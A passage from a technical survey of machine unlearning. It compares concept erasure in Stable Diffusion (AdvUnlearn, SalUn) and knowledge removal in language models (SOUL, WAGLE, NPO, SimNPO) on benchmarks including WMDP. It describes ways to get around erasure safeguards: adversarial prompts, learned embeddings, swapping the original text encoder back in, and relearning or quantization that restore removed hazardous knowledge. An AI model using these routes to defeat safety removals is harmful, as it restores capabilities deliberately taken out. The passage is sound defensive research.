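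SalUn had the opposite problem. Its average gap was 1.89 on a random 10% of CIFAR-10, but 24.51 on the hardest 10%. Membership inference classified 96.43% of the removed images as unseen, compared with 0.00% for Retrain. SalUn trains on wrong labels, which disturbs the model's answers on images that a retrained model would handle with confidence, so the removed images stand out. Fan, Jiancheng Liu and colleagues call this a false sense of unlearning. They also question whether retraining should define exact unlearning if it leaves the model's behaviour on the removed data unchanged. Their doubt seems right for safety, where the aim is to change what a model does, but retraining can still define exact unlearning for privacy because the data is gone.

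### AdvUnlearn: erasing a concept under attack

The attack results called for a defence as well as better tests. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, adapted adversarial training, a standard way to protect image classifiers, in which the model practises on attacks while it trains. Their method, AdvUnlearn, solves two problems, one inside the other:

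minimise over θ: ℓ_u(θ, c\*), where c\* = argmin over c′ near c of ℓ_atk(θ, c′).

Here θ stands for the weights in training, c is the concept to erase, such as "nudity", and c′ is an altered version of that prompt. The inner problem finds the most harmful alteration, c\*, using the attack loss

ℓ_atk(θ, c′) = E‖ε_θ(x_t | c′) − ε_o(x_t | c)‖².

As before, ε is a model's estimate of the noise in a partly finished image x_t. The loss is small when the erased model, given the altered prompt, behaves as the original model ε_o does when prompted for nudity. The outer problem is to change the weights to erase the concept under that altered prompt, using the ESD loss, which steers the image away from whatever the prompt describes. Each change to the weights requires a new attack, so the method alternates between the two problems for 1,000 rounds.

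In each round, the inner step puts an extra token in front of the prompt and adjusts the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, 30 times. Because the step changes these numbers directly, the token doesn't have to match a real word.

The first version damaged the generator. It cut the attack success rate on nudity from 73.24% to 43.48%, but FID rose from 18.18 to 26.48, and ordinary prompts gave visibly worse pictures. The researchers therefore added a penalty to the outer problem:

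ℓ_u(θ, c\*) = ℓ_ESD(θ, c\*) + γ E‖ε_θ(x_t | r) − ε_o(x_t | r)‖².

The prompts r are harmless phrases of the form "a photo of" an object. The penalty grows as the erased model's outputs for these prompts differ more from the original model's, and γ sets its weight. The researchers built a list of 243 such prompts and used five in each round. A language model first removed any that might lead to nudity. Without this filter, the final method's attack success rate was 38.03% instead of 21.13%.

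With the penalty, FID fell back to 19.88, but the attack success rate rose to 64.79%, so most of the protection was gone. AdvUnlearn fixed this by training Stable Diffusion's text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers. ESD and most other methods instead change the image network, which uses those numbers to remove noise.

| Nudity erasure on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Part trained | Attack success rate (%) | FID |
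|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | None | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Image network | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Image network | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| The same, with the retain penalty | Image network | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Much of the protection comes from erasing the concept in the text encoder. Plain ESD applied there lowers the attack success rate to 3.52% without adversarial training, but it ruins the images, with an FID of 59.10. The penalty makes erasing in the text encoder practical, and its weight, γ, controls the trade-off between safety and image quality. In a separate comparison, raising γ from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the attack success rate from 13.18% to 36.63%, while images matched their prompts better.

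The method is slow. Each round takes about 79 seconds on one graphics card, so 1,000 rounds take almost 22 hours. A version with a one-step attack takes about three and a half hours, and attacks on the resulting model succeed 28.87% of the time.

### How SalUn and AdvUnlearn held up

The same paper finally tested SalUn against adversarial prompts. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with results for the group's 2023 attack in the first three columns of figures and for a stronger attack on AdvUnlearn in the last. The researchers left SalUn out of the Van Gogh test because its developers had not designed it to erase artistic styles.

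| Erased material | ESD | SalUn | AdvUnlearn | AdvUnlearn, embedding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 73.24 | 11.27 | 21.13 | 39.44 |
| Van Gogh's style | 36 | – | 2 | 28 |
| Churches | 60 | 62 | 6 | 36 |
| Parachutes | 58 | 74 | 14 | 48 |
| Tench | 48 | 14 | 4 | 24 |
| Garbage trucks | 26 | 42 | 8 | 44 |

SalUn's robustness appears to vary by concept. It resisted the attack on nudity better than AdvUnlearn did, but its FID was 33.62, about twice the original model's. On churches it kept good image quality, with an FID of 17.38, but the attack succeeded 62% of the time. On tench the attack succeeded only 14% of the time, and image quality was still good, with an FID of 17.97.

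AdvUnlearn was more consistent. It cut ESD's failure rate on Van Gogh from 36% to 2% and on churches from 60% to 6%, with FIDs of 16.96 and 18.06. ScissorHands matched it on churches, but its FID was 68.02.

The embedding attack is harder to stop. It uses a few pictures of the erased concept to learn an embedding, which need not correspond to any word, that makes the model generate that concept. It raised AdvUnlearn's failure rate on nudity to 39.44%. This is weaker evidence of leftover knowledge than the same rate from a prompt attack would be. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that the technique can also teach a model to represent things that were not in its training data.

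A more direct reason to think the knowledge remains is that AdvUnlearn doesn't change the image network, which can presumably still draw nudity if it receives the right input. The researchers present the trained encoder as a part that users can plug into other models, but anyone who downloads an AdvUnlearn model can just as easily plug the original, publicly available encoder back in. AdvUnlearn is therefore a better defence for a company that runs the model on its own servers than for one that releases the weights.

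The encoder worked unevenly when plugged into other generators. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a close relative of the version the encoder came from, the attack success rate on nudity fell from 95.74% to 16.20%. In Protogen it fell from 83.10% to 42.96%, and in DreamShaper only from 90.14% to 61.27%.

### Retests in 2025 and 2026

Later work found a side effect that FID missed. In *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave the prompt "A person" to models from which nudity had been erased, and in their examples AdvUnlearn fails to draw a person. They also had people check generated images for harmless things that often appear alongside an erased concept, and found that existing methods often lose these too. FID compares whole collections of images, so a model can score well even when it can no longer draw one subject. AdvUnlearn's own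 results showed a sign of this problem. After nudity erasure, its CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, was 0.290, nearly as low as SalUn's 0.287 and well below the original model's 0.311. The filter on the retain prompts may be part of the cause, since prompts about people are the most likely to seem related to nudity.

*AEGIS* (2026) treats SalUn as the most robust earlier method for erasing nudity. It reports an attack success rate of 19.86% for SalUn under the P4D attack, compared with 12.68% in the 2024 AdvUnlearn paper. Its other SalUn figures, including the 11.27% and the FID of 33.62, match those from 2024, so they were probably copied rather than measured again.

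The same table lists AdvUnlearn at 80.14% under P4D, much worse than the 19.72% that Zhang, Chen and colleagues had reported. The comparison is doubtful because the higher figure may describe a model that the group never recommended. The table also lists AdvUnlearn at 64.79% under the group's own attack, which was the rate for the abandoned image-network version, but the FID it gives, 19.34, belongs to the text-encoder version.

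Adversarial training in general has had mixed results, and a low failure rate under one attack evidently doesn't guarantee a low rate under another. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) measures how often erased concepts reappear. Adversarial prompts raised ESD's rate from 26.5% to 66.7%, while Receler, another method that uses adversarial training, stayed at about 15%. In *AEGIS*, however, Receler's failure rate on nudity is 65.49% under P4D and 20.42% under a different attack.

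All these figures are hard to compare because their set-ups differ. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) say they built a shared test library for this reason. It runs twelve methods, including AdvUnlearn, under common conditions. They criticise UnlearnCanvas for covering a narrow range of methods and being hard to extend. UnlearnCanvas remains in use, however, as the main benchmark in *SAEmnesia* (2025), which describes the Stable Diffusion 1 family as still the standard setting for erasure research.

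Results on a newer generator, SDXL-Turbo, suggest that rankings from the older models may not carry over. In *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026), Unified Concept Editing was relatively weak on ordinary prompts but among the best under the group's 2023 attack, the reverse of its record on UnlearnCanvas. SAeUron, which forgot well on ordinary prompts, did worse under attack. The paper attributes this to the attack transferring poorly between models. If so, a low attack success rate on SDXL-Turbo may reflect a badly fitted attack more than a successful erasure.

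## 2024 to 2026: removing knowledge from language models

In 2024 the OPTML Group also released three papers on unlearning for language models. SOUL changes the optimizer, the procedure that uses gradients to update the weights. WAGLE selects which weights to update. *Simplicity Prevails* presents SimNPO, a method that changes the loss. Jiancheng Liu is the second of six authors on WAGLE and the fourth of eight on SOUL.

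### Benchmarks in place of Retrain

Cost is not the only obstacle to retraining a language model. Jia, Jiancheng Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, point out that it's also hard to work out which training documents taught the model the thing it should forget. Researchers therefore rely on benchmarks, and the group mainly used these:

- TOFU contains questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The model first learns about all of them, then has to forget some.
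- MUSE covers BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It tests whether a model can still recite the text, and separately whether it still knows what the text says.
- WMDP contains multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A good result is a low score here and an unchanged score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

TOFU and MUSE allow a kind of Retrain. Researchers add the material to an existing model by fine-tuning, so they can fine-tune a second copy without the forget set and compare the two. WMDP tests what a model learned in its original training, so no such copy exists.

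*SOUL* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adopts the definition of unlearning from the group's 2024 position paper, *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*. Under this definition, unlearning applies to a model's capabilities as well as to data and knowledge, and a model that refuses to answer but still holds the knowledge has not unlearned it.

All three methods start from the same objective:

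minimise over θ: ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + λ ℓ_r(θ; D_r).

The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model forgets the data in the forget set D_f, the retain loss ℓ_r is usually the ordinary training loss on the retain set D_r, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. Methods differ mostly in ℓ_f. Gradient difference uses gradient ascent on D_f, and preference optimization trains the model to refuse with answers such as "I don't know". Negative preference optimization (NPO) penalises the original answer without supplying a new one.

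### SOUL: repeating the influence update

The single step of influence-based unlearning had come close to Retrain on sparse classifiers, but on a language model one approximate step does too little. Jia and colleagues noticed that the formula has the same form as a step of Newton's method, a standard way to minimise a function by repeated steps:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η H⁻¹ g,

where g is the gradient, H is the Hessian and η is the step size. The influence update has a plus sign, because it moves away from the forget set. If it is one Newton step, then an optimizer can take many, and recalculate the gradient and curvature as it goes.

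Inverting H is still infeasible, so SOUL uses Sophia, an optimizer that other researchers designed for training language models. Sophia keeps one curvature estimate per weight in place of the full matrix:

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η clip(m_t / max(γh_t, ε), 1).

Here m_t and h_t are running averages of the gradient and the curvature estimates, and γ and ε are constants. The division gives smaller steps where the loss curves sharply. The clip limits the change to each weight, even when the curvature estimate is poor. SOUL updates the weights to lower the loss on the retain set and, for gradient difference, to raise the loss on the forget set.

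The table shows results for removing 10% of TOFU from LLaMA2-7B, a model with seven billion weights. Before unlearning, the model's accuracy was 85.25% on the forget set and 85.75% on the retain set.

| Forget loss | Forget-set accuracy, ordinary optimizer (%) | Forget-set accuracy, SOUL (%) | Retain-set accuracy, ordinary optimizer (%) | Retain-set accuracy, SOUL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 72.75 | 10.25 | 76.50 | 72.25 |
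| Preference optimization | 37.00 | 28.75 | 82.75 | 82.75 |
| NPO | 16.00 | 16.00 | 80.75 | 81.25 |

The gain is large for gradient difference and small or absent for NPO, which was already the best of the three at lowering accuracy on the forget set without much damage elsewhere. When asked about a forgotten author, a model unlearned using gradient difference with SOUL answered with a row of brackets, which few users would accept.

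The membership inference results are less encouraging. A score of 0.5 would mean that the test does no better than chance at detecting whether the model trained on the forgotten text. Preference optimization with SOUL scored 0.788, almost the same as the original model's 0.789, so the model had learned to refuse while the text remained recognisable as training data. Gradient difference with SOUL scored 0.216. Jia and colleagues count lower scores as better, but a score that far below 0.5 also identifies the forgotten text, because an attacker could reverse the test's guesses. The images removed with SalUn had stood out in a similar way.

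### WAGLE: choosing which weights to change

Pruning had helped image classifiers forget, so the group tried it on a language model. Jia and colleagues used a pruning method called Wanda to pick the weights that the unlearning method NPO would update on the TOFU benchmark. Forgetting got sharply worse as the share of updated weights fell. Wanda picks weights for their importance to the model's general performance, without using the forget set, so it can easily leave out the ones that matter for forgetting.

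WAGLE scores each weight on both counts. Suppose someone changes one weight slightly, and the model then readjusts so that it still does well on the retain set. The score estimates how much the forget loss has changed after that readjustment. With some approximations, it comes to

S_i ∝ θ_i [∇ℓ_f]_i − (1/γ) [∇ℓ_r]_i [∇ℓ_f]_i.

The first term is the direct effect of weight i on forgetting. The second term uses the gradients of both losses to correct for the readjustment, and γ now stands for the curvature of the retain loss. WAGLE updates the weights with the largest scores and freezes the rest, as SalUn does with a mask computed from only the forget set.

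These are the averages for NPO on TOFU, in percent. Unlearning efficacy combines four measures of forgetting, and utility combines six measures of the knowledge the model retains.

| Weights that NPO updates | Unlearning efficacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| All | 95.8 | 56.2 |
| Random selection | 95.5 | 42.3 |
| Selected by Wanda | 32.9 | 86.3 |
| Small add-on matrices (LoRA) | 94.0 | 68.0 |
| Selected by WAGLE | 96.0 | 61.9 |

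WAGLE forgot slightly more than full NPO and reduced utility less. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with fewer resources, kept more utility but forgot two points less. With the other two forget losses, WAGLE raised unlearning efficacy by about two points and left utility nearly unchanged.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Plain NPO kept 80.75% accuracy on the retain set in the SOUL paper but only 52.54% in the WAGLE paper, although both papers started with the same model and removed the same share of TOFU. WAGLE raised the lower figure to 59.08%. Forget-set accuracy was 14% to 16% in all three runs, so tuning NPO well probably helps more than choosing which weights it updates.

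The WMDP results are stronger. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B answered 54.0% of the biosecurity and cybersecurity questions correctly and scored 58.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Full NPO cut these scores to 31.3% and 37.5%, while NPO with WAGLE cut them to 29.7% and 50.3%. Gradient difference with WAGLE kept more general knowledge, with 31.3% on the hazardous questions and 55.3% on MMLU.

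WAGLE needs tuning for each task. Jia and colleagues set γ to 0.000001 for TOFU and WMDP, 10,000 for Harry Potter and 1,000,000 for reducing toxic language, and they also searched for the best share of weights to update. As a rule of thumb, they suggest a small γ when the retain set resembles the training data.

### NPO and its reference model

NPO came out earlier in 2024, and three of its four authors later worked on SimNPO. It adapts preference training, in which a model learns to favour good answers over bad ones, by treating every forget-set answer as a bad one. Its loss, averaged over the forget set, is

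−(2/β) log σ(−β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))).

The model being unlearned gives answer y to question x with probability π_θ(y|x), and the reference model, which is the model before unlearning, gives it with probability π_ref(y|x). The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the loss levels off. Gradient ascent can lower its loss without limit and ruin the model in the process, but NPO's loss cannot go below zero, so its gradient shrinks as the answer becomes much less likely than it was before unlearning.

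In effect, NPO performs gradient ascent with a weight on each example:

w = 2π_θ^β / (π_θ^β + π_ref^β).

Fan and colleagues identify a flaw in NPO that they call reference model bias. The loss depends only on the ratio between an answer's probability under the model being trained and its probability under the original model. Cutting one answer's probability from 0.9 to 0.09 therefore counts the same as cutting another's from 0.001 to 0.0001, although the model was never likely to give the second answer. As a result, NPO focuses too much on examples the model had barely learned and too little on those it had memorized. The two models are also identical at the first step, so every weight is exactly 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent, which can damage the model early on.

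SimNPO drops the reference model and divides by the length of the answer, |y|, measured in tokens:

−(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x) − γ).

The margin γ demands a lower probability before the pressure eases. Raising it hurt the model's utility, so the group normally set it to 0. The weight on each example then becomes

w′ = (1/|y|) · 2p^β / (1 + p^β),

where p is the average probability per token (the geometric mean). With β = 2.5, an answer with p = 0.9 gets about 0.87 before the division by length, and an answer with p = 0.3 gets about 0.09. SimNPO therefore works hardest from the start on what the model knows best. Length matters as well. If the well-known answer is 10 tokens long its final weight is 0.087, and if it is 40 tokens long, 0.022. Fan and colleagues argue that long answers are easier to unlearn and need less pressure.

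To test the diagnosis directly, they trained a model on only half of a TOFU forget set, so that it learned that half well and the other hardly at all, then unlearned both. They measured forget quality, the p-value from a statistical comparison with Retrain, where 1 is best. NPO scored 0.00 on the half used for training and 0.47 on the other, while SimNPO scored 0.70 on both. This is the best evidence for SimNPO because the test isolates the fault that the method is meant to fix.

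A toy experiment supports this. The group trained a small language model on random sequences of ten symbols, some to keep and some to forget. When one set of sequences to forget was much shorter than the other, NPO harmed the model's performance on the retained sequences more than SimNPO did for the same level of forgetting on the short ones.

### How SimNPO scored

The table compares SimNPO with NPO. The MUSE and WMDP scores run from 0 to 100, except the privacy score, for which 0 means a perfect match with Retrain.

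| Measure | Original | Retrain | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 5% removed: forget quality | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| TOFU, 5% removed: utility | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| MUSE News: reciting the removed text | 58.29 | 20.75 | 2.53 | 2.34 |
| MUSE News: knowing the removed facts | 62.93 | 33.32 | 56.93 | 44.84 |
| MUSE News: privacy score | −98.71 | 0 | 108.91 | 72.93 |
| MUSE News: knowledge kept | 54.31 | 53.79 | 37.58 | 39.65 |
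| MUSE Books: knowledge kept | 67.01 | 74.50 | 23.71 | 48.27 |
| WMDP: biosecurity accuracy | 65 | – | 26 | 26 |
| WMDP: MMLU | 59 | – | 44 | 48 |

SimNPO is consistently better than NPO at preserving what the model should keep, and the difference is largest on the Harry Potter books. Its lead in forget quality means less than it seems to, because a high p-value only means that the test found no clear difference from Retrain. Both 0.79 and 0.99 pass comfortably, as do NPO's 0.29 and SimNPO's 0.45 when the forget set is 10% of TOFU.

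The paper's TOFU tables also appear to contain a labelling error in two columns, which are best ignored. Scores in these columns should rise as the model forgets, but gradient ascent, which destroys the model, scores 0.00 in both, about the same as a model that has forgotten nothing.

On the news articles, SimNPO almost stopped the model from reciting the text, but the model retained much more knowledge of the content than Retrain did. On the books, SimNPO removed too much, scoring zero for both recitation and knowledge, while Retrain scored 14.30 and 28.90. The paper gives the privacy score for the books as −19.82 in its table but −31.17 in its text.

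SimNPO does not outperform RMU overall on WMDP. RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals in a few layers, left biosecurity accuracy at 32% but kept MMLU at 57%. SimNPO lowered biosecurity accuracy to 26%, about the same as guessing among four options, but lost 11 points on MMLU. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that SimNPO hasn't solved this trade-off, especially when the aim is to remove a whole area of knowledge.

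### Independent tests of SimNPO

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, compared eight methods on TOFU and gave each 27 tuning trials, which addresses some of the doubt about baselines. SimNPO had the highest overall score at 0.53, just ahead of RMU at 0.52. The retrained model, which never saw the forget set, scored 0.58. NPO scored only 0.15 because it forgot too much, which made the removed data easy to detect. Dorna and colleagues warn that the ranking changes greatly if the scores are combined differently, so SimNPO's first place matters less than how close its forgetting score (0.32) came to the retrained model's (0.31).

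Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning*, found much worse results with a new measure. It covers only the words that carry the answer, such as a name, and compares the model's confidence in them with the confidence expected from a model that never learned them. SimNPO had the best score in five of six settings. But when the task was to remove 10% of the data from LLaMA2-7B, its score was about 10⁻³⁰, while Retrain scored 1. Every other method, including gradient ascent, did about as badly, so these may have been gentle runs that changed the models very little. Even so, the result shows that a good forget quality score guarantees little.

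A model can also pass a test because the questions are too similar to those it trained on. In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) asked each question in up to 15 wordings and counted a fact as forgotten only if the model got every version wrong. They used real but little-known historical facts, such as details of the Cod Wars between Britain and Iceland. The original model could answer 76% of the questions in at least one wording. After NPO it could answer 6%. After SimNPO it could still answer 32%, and its general responses were much worse than before. On a second benchmark, about famous people, the model could still answer 42.7% of the direct questions after SimNPO and 50.4% after NPO, with little loss of response quality in either case. Singh and colleagues were promoting their own method, JensUn, which did better on both benchmarks. The large difference between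 the two benchmarks suggests that SimNPO's results depend heavily on the task and the tuning.

Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, wrote two sets of questions about the same claims from computer-science papers and unlearned only one set. With SimNPO and a retain loss, exact answers on that set fell from 94.21% to 64.73%, while accuracy on the other set stayed at 89.17%. When they swapped the sets, accuracy fell from 89.17% to 46.08% on the newly targeted questions and barely changed on the other set. In both cases, the model became worse at the targeted questions but kept the claims behind them.

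The difference from TOFU is probably due to where the knowledge came from. TOFU's invented authors appear only in a short round of fine-tuning, while a published claim may appear in many of the papers a model was trained on. Consistent with this, Paul and colleagues found that forgetting spread from one set of questions to the other more often for papers with few citations. The claims in WMDP may also appear in many papers, so Paul and colleagues' result is more relevant to safety than a good score on TOFU.

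### Relearning

Relearning is the return of removed knowledge after a little further training. It matters most for models with public weights, because anyone can train those further. Fan and colleagues retrained their unlearned models on a fifth of the TOFU forget set and measured forget quality as training went on. SimNPO's forget quality started higher than NPO's and declined more slowly, and it held up equally well whether the retraining used the shortest answers or a random sample. Because it still declined, the test shows only that SimNPO resists relearning better than NPO does.

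Training a model on the forget set can teach it the facts again, which makes it hard to tell how much knowledge had survived unlearning. Training on other material is a better test. Singh and colleagues found that gradient difference cut the share of questions the model could answer to 2%, but fine-tuning on unrelated material raised it to 51%. That material contained none of the forgotten facts, so the model must have retained them. With RMU, the share rose only from 12% to 14%. With the longer version of JensUn, it stayed at 3%, even when the further training used closely related questions. The experiment did not include SimNPO.

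Dorna and colleagues also discuss a simpler way to expose leftover knowledge, which is to store the weights with less precision, as people often do to run a model on cheaper hardware. Earlier work had found that this could reverse a good privacy score on MUSE. SimNPO's privacy results use the same measure, which is a reason to be cautious about them.

The OPTML Group addressed this problem in a 2025 paper, *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, which doesn't list Jiancheng Liu as an author. It combines unlearning with sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model to keep a low loss even after the most harmful small change to its weights. AdvUnlearn is similar but trains the model against changes to the prompt instead. Singh and colleagues credit the 2025 approach with reducing relearning but report that the forgotten knowledge still comes back in some settings.
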